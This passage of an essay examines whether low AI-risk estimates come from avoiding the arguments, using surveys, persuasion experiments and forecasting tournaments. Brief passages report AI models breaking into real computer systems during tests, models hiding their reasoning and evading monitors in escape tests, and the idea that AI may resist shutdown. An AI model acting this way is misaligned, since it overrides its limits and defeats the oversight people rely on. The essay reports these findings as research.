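(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 14%

So someone who refuses evidence can reasonably be somewhat reassured by hearing no bad news. But they will be too reassured if they overestimate how much bad news would have reached them, which is an easy mistake for someone who has arranged not to hear it.

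Silence can also come from people who have something to hide. A restaurant with a good hygiene rating has reason to display it, so diners should be suspicious of a restaurant that doesn't display its rating. Hagenbach and Saucet, in *Motivated Skepticism*, tested this reasoning in games where one player decided what to disclose and the other had to work out the truth. Players were less suspicious when suspicion would have hurt their opinion of themselves than when the subject was neutral, but they were no more suspicious than in the neutral case when suspicion would have flattered them. Like most of the evidence for asymmetric updating, this result concerns what people want to believe about themselves, so it is weaker evidence about how they judge a danger that threatens everyone.

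## Whether low AI risk estimates come from not engaging with the arguments

Refusing evidence about a danger doesn't, on average, lower people's estimates of it. But if the risk from AI is high, people who ignore the evidence will mostly give estimates that are too low. Many people who think the risk is high believe that those with low estimates haven't taken in the arguments, and they often claim that fear is the reason. These two claims need separate evidence, because people ignore most subjects without being afraid of them.

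### Who makes the charge

*The difficult psychology of existential risk*, an essay by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, describes how some people cope with the thought of extinction by denying it and others by keeping it apart from the rest of their lives. The essay quotes Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, on why he took so long to worry: "I didn't want to think too much about it."

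*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) advises campaigners not to lead with extinction. It relies on terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of death defend their self-esteem and their worldview. On this account, people who hear that AI could kill everyone dismiss the message to protect themselves. The paper says that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with it".

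Some prominent people in the field have blamed delays in making AI safe on complacency or denial, including researchers' reluctance to face unsettling risks. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) used AI models to extract the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show. A revised version, which covers episodes up to March 2026, lists six speakers who made this argument.

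Bengio's remark is the most direct evidence of a motive, because he was describing himself. But he was mainly describing pride, since he said it was hard to accept that his life's work might be dangerous. That could explain why some AI researchers avoided the arguments, but most people don't have a career in AI to defend.

PauseAI also writes that most people first react with ridicule and disbelief, and that fear often comes only after long thought. If so, fear can't explain the first reaction, because someone who finds the danger ridiculous doesn't dread it yet.

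Trippenbach and colleagues base their case for avoidance on general psychology, not on records of people refusing to hear about AI. They also tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk were the least effective at mobilizing people in every demographic group, while messages about jobs and children were the most effective. But a message can fail for reasons other than avoidance, such as people finding it implausible or remote. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest two such reasons themselves: people underestimate exponential growth, and they struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced.

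Their data on internet searches also fit the theory poorly. The public rarely searched for "AI extinction", but searches rose sharply in August 2025 after news stories about a teenager who killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. Those stories are also about death, yet people looked for more of them. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the rise to how easily parents can imagine losing a child. That is plausible, but it means that being easy to picture mattered more than being a reminder of death. The researchers also report that about 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, which is hard to reconcile with widespread denial.

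### What AI experts know about the arguments

The claim that skeptics don't know the arguments has better support. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, most of whom had published at a leading AI conference. The 111 who responded rated how well they knew various terms from AI safety research and from machine learning in general.

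One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with almost anything. A system whose only goal is to prove theorems can't prove any after someone shuts it down. The idea is central to many arguments about AI risk because it suggests that an AI system might resist its operators even if nobody designed it to.

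| Term | Rough meaning | Experts who had never heard of it or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue what people value | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems that are more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Different goals leading to the same intermediate goals | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
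| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on the available data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent how many variables depend on each other | 41% |

The last two terms come from ordinary machine learning, and more than 40% of the experts barely knew those either. Specialists often don't know the vocabulary of neighboring specialties, so their ignorance of "instrumental convergence" needs no special explanation. But it means that a person can be an expert in AI without studying the case for AI risk.

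Field found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% thought that people could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. The other differences were smaller. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Of the experts who knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well, 29% thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others. The better-informed group had only about 23 people, so about three changed answers would have closed the gap.

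Experts can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of the experts (51%) agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what instrumental convergence means. Since 63% barely knew the term, at least 14% accepted the idea while barely knowing its name.

Much of the correlation may come from the roughly 9% of respondents who worked on AI safety, most of them recruited through a fellowship in the field. They were far less likely than the others to think the risks overstated, and they presumably knew the terms from their work. If they averaged 3.5 on Field's familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, and everyone else averaged 1.1, the correlation would be about −0.2 even if familiarity made no difference within either group.

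Field also ran a small experiment in which each expert rated nine statements about AI, read one of four passages chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three were warnings about technology, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article about preventing the misuse of AI that did not mention extinction. If experts were unconcerned only because they hadn't encountered the arguments, the warnings should have made them more concerned.

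They became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. A passage that takes less than five minutes to read is also a poor substitute for a body of research. Some readers did engage with what they read. One objected to drawing conclusions about the future from a trend on a graph, and another complained that the writing was dramatic but offered no evidence.

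*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a similar pattern in a larger survey, the October 2023 survey of AI researchers mentioned in the first section. Researchers who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher estimates. Only 15% of those invited responded (2,778 people), but the invitations described the subject only vaguely, which made it less likely that worried researchers responded at a higher rate than others. The answers are now more than three years old, though, and we can't tell from them whether thinking about the risk raised anyone's estimate.

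About 55% of researchers in the same survey made the opposite charge, that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. It is easy to accuse anyone who disagrees of ignorance, and in this case each side knows something the other often doesn't. Field found that the most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning.

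A low estimate may also come from how the question is asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites a 2023 study in which Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways. Those who first saw the odds of some other unlikely events gave answers that were lower by a factor of nearly a million. Both groups presumably knew equally little about AI, so ignorance can't explain the difference.

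### Worry may come before study

These surveys show that many AI experts don't know the standard arguments, and that those who do tend to be more worried. Learning the arguments could make people worry, as advocates of the charge infer. The correlation Field found could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to study AI risk and learn its vocabulary than people who think the danger is absurd.

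Selection can also leave mostly believers among the people who have heard all the arguments for a claim. In *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, Noosphere89 (2025) quotes the economist Philip Trammell's explanation. People listen to a first round of arguments for an unusual claim, and those who aren't convinced leave. The others go on to a second round, and so on. He assumes that how convincing an argument seems to someone depends partly on its real strength and partly on chance.

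Suppose that 1,000 people hear the first round, and that each round convinces 60% of those who hear it.

| | People who hear it | People it convinces |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Round 2 | 600 | 360 |
| Round 3 | 360 | 216 |

Of the 360 people who have heard the whole case, 60% believe it. If all 1,000 had stayed to the end, and accepting one step didn't make anyone more likely to accept the next, only 216 (22%) would have accepted every step. In a survey of all 1,000, the people who had engaged most with the arguments would be the most likely to believe them, but this correlation would greatly overstate how many skeptics would change their minds if they kept listening.

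The believers would also feel very secure, because each skeptic rejected a step that most people who heard it accepted, and so would seem to have made an elementary mistake. But skeptics reject different steps, and a case can be weak overall even if each step convinces most people who hear it.

The case for AI risk could still be right. If the arguments were strong enough to convince 90% of listeners at each round, 90% of those who heard everything would believe it, compared with 73% if everyone had stayed. Believers would be overrepresented among the well informed either way, so their share of that group is weak evidence about who is right.

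The quality of the criticism might be better evidence. In a reply to Noosphere89, the commenter Raemon describes holding back from the arguments for AI risk because clever people might make a false claim sound convincing. Over four years, Raemon became more worried, partly because the critics' replies seemed to miss the main points. Noosphere89 accepts that poor criticism is some evidence, but thinks it is limited because skeptics tend to leave early, and those with the best objections may have left before writing them down. Stefan Schubert makes a related point on the same forum, that people who find AI less important are less visible because they take less part in the debate about it.

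### The reasons skeptics give

Asking skeptics for their reasons shows whether they have any, though not whether those were what first convinced them. In 2023, many AI scientists and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, a study by a research organization, reports how Americans responded. In one survey, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. In a second, which appears to date from the same year, 31% disagreed, and the researchers sorted their explanations by theme:

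| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5.0% |
| The idea comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The most common reason for disagreeing with the statement is about priorities. A person could put the risk at 5% and still think governments should deal with climate change first, so disagreeing doesn't necessarily mean having a low estimate of AI risk.

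Some answers suggest that people hadn't encountered the arguments. One person admitted to not fully understanding AI and didn't see why someone couldn't just shut off a dangerous computer. Writers on AI risk have standard replies to this, including instrumental convergence, and to the objections that AI has no feelings and no body. But the themes of control, capability and physical bodies together cover at most about 14% of those who disagreed, and less if some answers fell under more than one theme.

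Many more people said that AI wasn't a threat yet. Rethink Priorities notes that they often treated this as settling the matter, without explaining why a future danger needs no preparation. One person mentioned that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't even take dictation reliably. That was reasonable in 2023, but it goes out of date as AI improves, so people who give this reason have more to gain from following the news than people who think climate change is more urgent.

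People are unlikely to write "I find this too frightening to think about", so these answers can't rule out fear. PauseAI argues that people who dismiss the warnings as a conspiracy or a cult find those explanations comforting. But a comforting belief can still be sincere, and PauseAI also advises its supporters to be patient with skeptics, who "probably haven't been shown the same information". That explanation differs from denial, because people who don't know that information exists aren't avoiding it.

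It is harder to attribute a low estimate to not engaging with the arguments when the skeptic has already heard them. Field cites public statements in which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99% and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, put it below 1%. Truong and colleagues compared what the two men said on a podcast. LeCun expected AI to improve gradually enough for people to fix problems, and thought that good AI systems could counter bad ones. Yampolskiy argued that nobody can control a system that keeps modifying itself, and that extinction leaves no second chance. LeCun had plainly heard of the danger but expected the technology to develop differently.

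Truong and colleagues found the same pattern more widely. They compared arguments from optimistic and pessimistic guests in 7,526 pairs that disagreed about existential risk, and looked for the points where the disagreement began:

| Kind of disagreement | Share of starting points | Share expected from how often speakers made such claims |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
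| What is or has been the case | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Optimistic and pessimistic podcast guests mostly disagreed about how AI would behave and what would happen next. If the optimists had simply missed important facts, the two groups should have disagreed about facts more often. However, podcast guests are unusually well informed, so this result doesn't apply to people who have never thought about the subject. Another limitation is that the researchers used AI models to classify the arguments.

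The optimists in these interviews had psychological explanations of their own. Two speakers attributed the fear of AI to a century of stories about robot uprisings. A third thought that eminent scientists feared losing their status as the cleverest people around, and a fourth compared belief in AI doom to a new religion. These explanations may be true of some people, as denial may be true of others, but they don't show whether AI is dangerous.

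Anyone who looked for a careful case against AI risk would have had trouble finding one. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observe that journalists have given critics plenty of attention, but academics have rarely set out the criticisms rigorously. They reconstruct three criticisms. The first is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, the second emphasizes human failings, and the third is that people will have opportunities to intervene.

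The distraction argument is that warnings of extinction increase hype and investment, give technology executives too much influence over policy, and turn politicians' attention to the future. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that the warnings caused the investment. They think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted the money and that the resulting progress made people worry. But the distraction argument, like the most common answer in the American survey, is about priorities, so someone who accepts it may have no particular estimate of the risk.

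### Why an argument is not like a medical test

It can be sensible not to listen to arguments about AI risk, because the people who present them usually want to persuade and choose which evidence to mention. Medical test results, by contrast, depend on the patient's body, and the laboratory has no stake in whether they are positive.

In the last section's example, a report had an 80% chance of being alarming if a danger was real and a 20% chance if it wasn't, so an alarming one raised a person's estimate from 20% to 50%. Now suppose that a campaigner has five such reports and shows the person an alarming one if there is one. If the danger is real, at least one report will almost certainly be alarming. If it isn't, the chance of at least one is still 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%. A reader who knows how the campaigner chose the report should therefore put the danger at

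(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.67) = 27%

A reader who doesn't allow for the campaigner's choice will raise their estimate to 50% two times in three even when there is no danger. If all five reports are reassuring, they will lower it to 5.9%. Their estimate will average 38%, nearly twice what it should be. Someone who refuses to read anything will stay at 20%, which is right on average.

Good's theorem that free information can't hurt doesn't apply to this reader, because it assumes that people expect to revise their beliefs correctly. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, describes the problem in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He found a crank's account of ancient history convincing, then found the experts' rebuttal equally convincing, and then the crank's reply. He concluded that in a field he didn't know well, false arguments could seem as good to him as true ones,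 so he should stop letting arguments there change his mind. Alexander takes AI risk seriously, and he recognizes that people who follow this policy will also miss some surprising truths.

Many people have another reason to be wary of arguments about AI risk, which is that people have often predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong, as PauseAI acknowledges. Someone who listened to every such prediction would waste a lot of time, and might eventually hear one they couldn't refute but shouldn't believe.

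However, this defense has limits. A reader who can allow for the campaigner's choice still learns something, since the estimate of 27% is better informed than the original 20%. The defense also applies equally to reassuring arguments, which often come from people who sell or invest in AI. It therefore doesn't justify someone who refuses to hear warnings because the speakers want to persuade, but willingly reads an AI company's reassurances.

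Worried people can avoid information too. Someone who has left a career to work on AI safety, or whose friends all share their fears, might find it painful to learn that the danger was small. A safety researcher could find it as hard to accept that their work might be unnecessary as Bengio found it to accept that his might be dangerous. Like avoidance by skeptics, this is a possibility. But worried people also have a reason to seek out information that skeptics don't have, because learning that the danger was small would bring them relief.

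### What someone who stopped reading in 2024 has missed

Much of the evidence about AI is recent, and some of it comes from sources other than campaigners. Someone who made up their mind in 2024 and has ignored the subject since has missed some developments that suggest the risk is higher and some that suggest it is lower.

Some of the news is alarming, such as the four cases that the AI company Anthropic examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In each case, its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In 2023, an AI system breaking into other people's computers without anyone intending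 it was mostly a thought experiment.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the best models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. The models have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. When testers told them to escape from a weakly secured simulation, recent models got past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than earlier ones did. These findings are relevant to low risk estimates that depend on people noticing trouble in time.

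In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in AI models, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is reassuring, because if AI can help make AI safe, safety research may keep up with more powerful systems. But the agents worked on small models and on problems researchers already knew how to measure, and the most worrying failures may be ones nobody can measure yet.

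Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), accept that AI will transform society and keep improving quickly. They argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what AI can do. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. The paper makes an argument and adds no new observation, but it shows that people can follow the subject closely without expecting superintelligence to take over. It also gives someone who was skeptical in 2024 a better position than "AI isn't capable of much".

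Even the alarming reports contain some good news. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, and it published the results itself. A company has reason to play down its own security failures, though critics who think AI companies profit from making their products sound powerful may not be impressed by the disclosure.

How much this evidence should change someone's estimate depends on their starting estimate. Suppose a person put the risk at 0.1% and then read two alarming reports and two reassuring ones. If the risk is real, each alarming report is three times as likely and each reassuring one is half as likely. Together the reports multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × ½ × ½ = 2.25, which raises the estimate to about 0.2%. The alarming reports alone would raise it to 0.9%. Getting from 0.1% to 10% would take more than four alarming reports of this strength and no reassuring ones.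 So if 10% is the right figure, most of this person's error would come from how they judged the risk before they stopped reading, and only a small part from two years of missed news.

### Nobody has counted the refusals

The claim that people avoid the arguments out of fear has the least evidence behind it. Researchers have offered people the results of genetic tests, HIV tests and IQ tests and recorded who turned them down. No published study appears to have done the same with information about AI risk, so nobody knows how often people refuse it, let alone how often they refuse out of fear.

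Field's survey comes closest to testing this, though it wasn't designed to. Of the 111 participating experts, 24 left before the questions after the reading. A passage about AI safety may have put some of them off, but people abandon surveys for many reasons, including boredom. Since Field assigned the passages at random, a higher dropout rate among people given one of the three warnings than among those given the *WIRED* article would be some evidence of avoidance. But with an average of six people leaving per passage, only a very large difference would be distinguishable from chance.

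## What happens to estimates when people hear the arguments about AI risk

If people give low AI risk estimates because they haven't heard the evidence, hearing it should raise their estimates. Researchers have tested this by asking people for estimates before and after presenting arguments about AI risk. A rise doesn't prove that explanation, because a persuasive speaker can raise estimates whether or not the danger is real. The results also depend on who is listening, since people who go to a talk about human extinction are willing to hear about it.

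### A book talk at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people went to a public event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the danger of advanced AI. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the case for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had collected beforehand. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

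*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports an anonymous survey of the audience before and after the event. The survey asked for the probability of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, in almost the same words as the 2023 survey of AI researchers. It also told people to assume that AI companies would go ahead largely without outside interference, which may have raised their answers. People chose one of seven ranges, and 89 answered both times.

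The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Counting each answer as the middle of its range, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) gave the same answer twice, while 29 went up and 6 went down. Those who had heard least about the subject moved most:

| Heard about AI risk before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
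| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.)

If this pattern arose because the newcomers had been missing evidence that the others already had, the newcomers should have started with lower estimates and then caught up. But familiarity with the subject did not predict people's starting estimates, and after the event the less familiar people gave higher estimates than the more familiar ones (a correlation of −0.25).

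One explanation is that an hour was long enough to hear the case for AI risk but not to learn all the objections that well-read people know. Another is that the newcomers who came may have been worried already, since someone who has heard little about AI risk and finds it absurd will probably stay at home. In that case, ignorance and low estimates could be linked among the public but not among the people at the event. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the talk, when some people whose minds it had changed may have decided that they couldn't have known much before.

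The audience was not typical. Its median estimate before the talk was about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll.

Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience chose to come and that some people may have felt pressure to give higher answers after an hour of hearing about the danger. Anonymity would have reduced this pressure but not removed it. The researchers were also the speaker and the moderator, and Soares has an interest in showing that his case convinces people. There was no comparison group of people who answered the survey twice without hearing the talk. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the share of people whose estimates rose drops from 33% to 22%.

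Even with these reservations, the talk probably raised estimates. A difference of 29 against 6 would hardly ever arise by chance, and it would be odd for social pressure to affect newcomers so much more than experts. But the survey ended with the event, so we don't know how long the new estimates lasted.

### Short arguments and headlines

Members of the public hardly change their estimates of AI risk after reading a single argument. In 2024, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, polled about 570 Americans in four rounds for *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated the chance again.

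In the first round, which paired the arguments with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. Many of those who lowered their estimates said they had found the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in the second and fourth rounds, and estimates rose overall. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

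The fall in the first round came from only 40 people, but a split that uneven would happen by chance about once in 80 times. The rise in the main poll is less certain. If 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered theirs, a gap that large would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

As a check, AI Impacts included an argument whose only claim was that AI might contribute a great deal to making music, introduced like the others as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. It was also the third worst at raising estimates, so two real arguments did worse. Some of the movement in the poll was therefore a response to being asked twice, or noise. People moved more in both directions when they answered with a slider, probably because it is hard to hit the same number again.

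The argument that did worst was that experts give "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" to human extinction. As one reader pointed out, most people had started above that, since the median estimate before reading was 11% and the mean was 24%. Someone who says 11% and then learns that experts say 5% has good reason to lower their estimate, so not all the facts people are missing about AI risk are alarming.

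The starting figures fit poorly with the idea that ignorance keeps estimates low, because the public, most of whom had not studied the subject, gave a median twice as high as that of AI researchers. The same reader doubted that people meant their answers, because the world would look quite different if the typical person really expected a one in nine chance of extinction. People also gave much lower answers when they had to choose from buttons that included "less than 1%". These answers are too unreliable for a change of 1.3 points to mean much.

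The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human activity getting out of control through dangerous tools, rapid change or people's own bad aims. Arguments about AI systems with their own goals came next. So instrumental convergence and other ideas that most of Field's experts barely knew may not be the ones that would worry the public most.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three larger randomized experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in 2024. Some people read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about the benefits of AI, and a comparison group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

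The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10. Ratings on that scale rose by 0.31 points, which could have been chance once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons they had made.

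Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random, so the headlines must have caused most of the difference. We can't say the same of the talk at Harvard. But the effect was small, and a capability rating isn't a probability. A person can become surer that AI could cause a catastrophe and still think it very unlikely to. Five headlines also contain hardly any evidence, so readers may have been responding to how serious the newspapers seemed.

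The experiments count against one account of avoidance, from Trippenbach and colleagues, who expect people to dismiss messages that remind them of death. If most people did that, headlines about human extinction should have left their ratings unchanged or lowered them. Instead, the average rating rose, although some individuals may have reacted the other way.

Longer explanations may have a larger effect. In a pilot study, Noah Wilson, who argues for more public outreach on AI risk, had people read a three-minute article using the researcher Ajeya Cotra's analogy between a very young business owner and people trying to control a superior intelligence. Afterwards, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. But "more concerned" could describe someone whose risk estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 1% to 50%. Among Field's readers, who were experts and read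 for up to five minutes, concern rose by an amount too small to distinguish from chance.

### Learning and persuasion

People who hear an argument about AI risk may raise their estimates because they learn a fact they didn't know or notice a flaw in their reasoning. They may also raise them because the speaker is confident, an example is vivid, or they have heard only one side. Only learning would show that their old estimates were too low because they lacked evidence.

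Kestin and Soares suggest that their audience was updating its beliefs, because people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident. The average confidence rating rose from 2.72 to 3.02 out of 5, and the newcomers' rating rose by 0.80. But the increase would also fit a successful sales pitch, which makes customers more confident too. Someone who has just learned that a subject is more complicated than they thought might reasonably become less confident, at least for a while.

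The direction of the change is more informative. As the marked cards example showed, people can't expect honest evidence to move their estimates in a direction they know beforehand. A whole audience can still move the same way for good reasons, because everyone hears the same talk and the talk may be better than they had reason to expect. But if an audience's estimates rise whenever the speaker is worried and fall whenever the speaker is reassuring, the audience isn't allowing for who is speaking.

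The polls by AI Impacts suggest that many people give weight to whichever arguments they are shown. Adding counterarguments reversed the direction in which estimates moved, though counterarguments to AI risk are easy to imagine, and a careful reader of a one-sided argument would already have allowed for them. The counterarguments may instead have been better than people expected, but this is less likely. A reader suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, and wondered whether that would reverse the direction again.

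*Just the Facts* (2026) separates the two more carefully in examining why conversations with an AI model reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In one version, the researchers told the model to inform people without trying to persuade them. In another, they told it to persuade people without using evidence. Some participants knew that the model would try to change their minds, and for others the researchers presented the conversation as a debate. A second study replaced the conversation with a single message or with a chat about an unrelated topic, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

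In this design, people who are learning should change their minds when they get only information, and less when they get only rhetoric. Knowing that someone is trying to convince them should make little difference, provided they can check the facts. The studies of AI risk described so far did not vary these conditions. The music argument came closest, since it had the introduction of an alarming argument without the content, and people reacted to it much as they did to the others.

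Facts and persuasion are also harder to separate on AI risk than on conspiracy theories. Someone who thinks the moon landing was a hoax can learn facts that contradict the claim. But no fact settles whether AI will cause human extinction, and most of the case for the risk is reasoning about systems that nobody has built yet. People's conclusions therefore depend on how far they trust that kind of reasoning.

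### Forecasters who argued for months

An hour's talk may be too short to tell learning from persuasion, but some people have spent months on the arguments. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 people estimated the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers. Some were experts in these fields, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on short-term questions. The organizers gave them incentives to write good explanations and to persuade each other.

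Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, found that experts and superforecasters disagreed almost as much after exchanging millions of words as they had at the start. They disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A later article, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), also reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

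Critics replied that the superforecasters had not really heard the case. Scott Alexander wrote that many participants had probably never heard the arguments, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions might not be enough, even for a smart person. One participant noticed no one with much machine learning expertise, and another said that people had stopped contributing as the tournament went on.

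In response to these objections, the organizers ran a second project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which brought together 11 skeptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had given less than a 1% chance of extinction from AI in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended or approved them for their ability to explain the case for concern.

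The organizers paid everyone by the hour for up to ten hours a week over eight weeks. The skeptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, along with other material on AI risk. They could question AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each skeptic had a video call with a concerned participant, and both had to summarize what the other believed. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

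This is how their estimates of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 changed:

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The median skeptic's odds rose by a factor of 1.2, but would have had to rise by a factor of about 250 to reach the concerned group's final estimate of 20%. Five skeptics raised their estimates for reasons other than a typing error, and four lowered theirs. In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised them.

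Some of this movement came from events outside the discussion. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were beginning to talk about AI regulation. Three of the six concerned people who became less worried cited the response of governments or the public. Only one cited an argument about the past, after reconsidering how often other species went extinct once humans arrived.

### Why the skeptics stayed skeptical

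At the end of the study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked all participants for the best arguments on each side and compared the lists. The skeptics correctly attributed to the concerned group the arguments that progress is fast, that making AI safe is technically hard, that companies have reasons to be careless, and that AI systems with different goals may seek power. The concerned group described the skeptics' arguments just as well. Some participants still complained that the other group misunderstood them, and people can summarize an argument without grasping why others find it convincing. But these skeptics had clearly heard the case for AI risk.

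The skeptics' reasons were mostly about what to trust. They thought many things would have to go wrong for everyone to die by 2100, and that killing the last people in remote places would be very hard. They gave little weight to long chains of reasoning that lacked real examples. They started from the idea that the world usually changes slowly, unlike the concerned group, who began with the idea that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones.

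Even the skeptics gave a median estimate of 30% that AI would cause some very bad outcome in the next thousand years, such as extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery. The concerned group's median was 40%. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They disagreed far more about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450.

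People who could not bear to think about the danger would be unlikely to give a 30% chance of disaster. But it may be more comfortable to place the disaster centuries away, and the project does not rule out that wishful thinking partly shaped when the skeptics expected it. The same suspicion applies to the concerned group, which had heard the best skeptics available and still put the risk more than a hundred times higher.

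The skeptics' persistence shows that people can know the arguments well and still give a low estimate, but not how common such people are. Rosenberg and colleagues chose skeptics who had stayed below 1% after four months in the tournament, which excluded anyone the arguments had already moved to 1% or higher. Similarly, a study of people who still smoke after years of health warnings would find that warnings have little effect on them.

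It isn't unusual for both sides of an adversarial collaboration to keep their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked on joint projects with their opponents whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. The scholars rarely gave up their original theories. So explaining the AI skeptics' stubbornness doesn't require a cause specific to AI, such as a fear of extinction.

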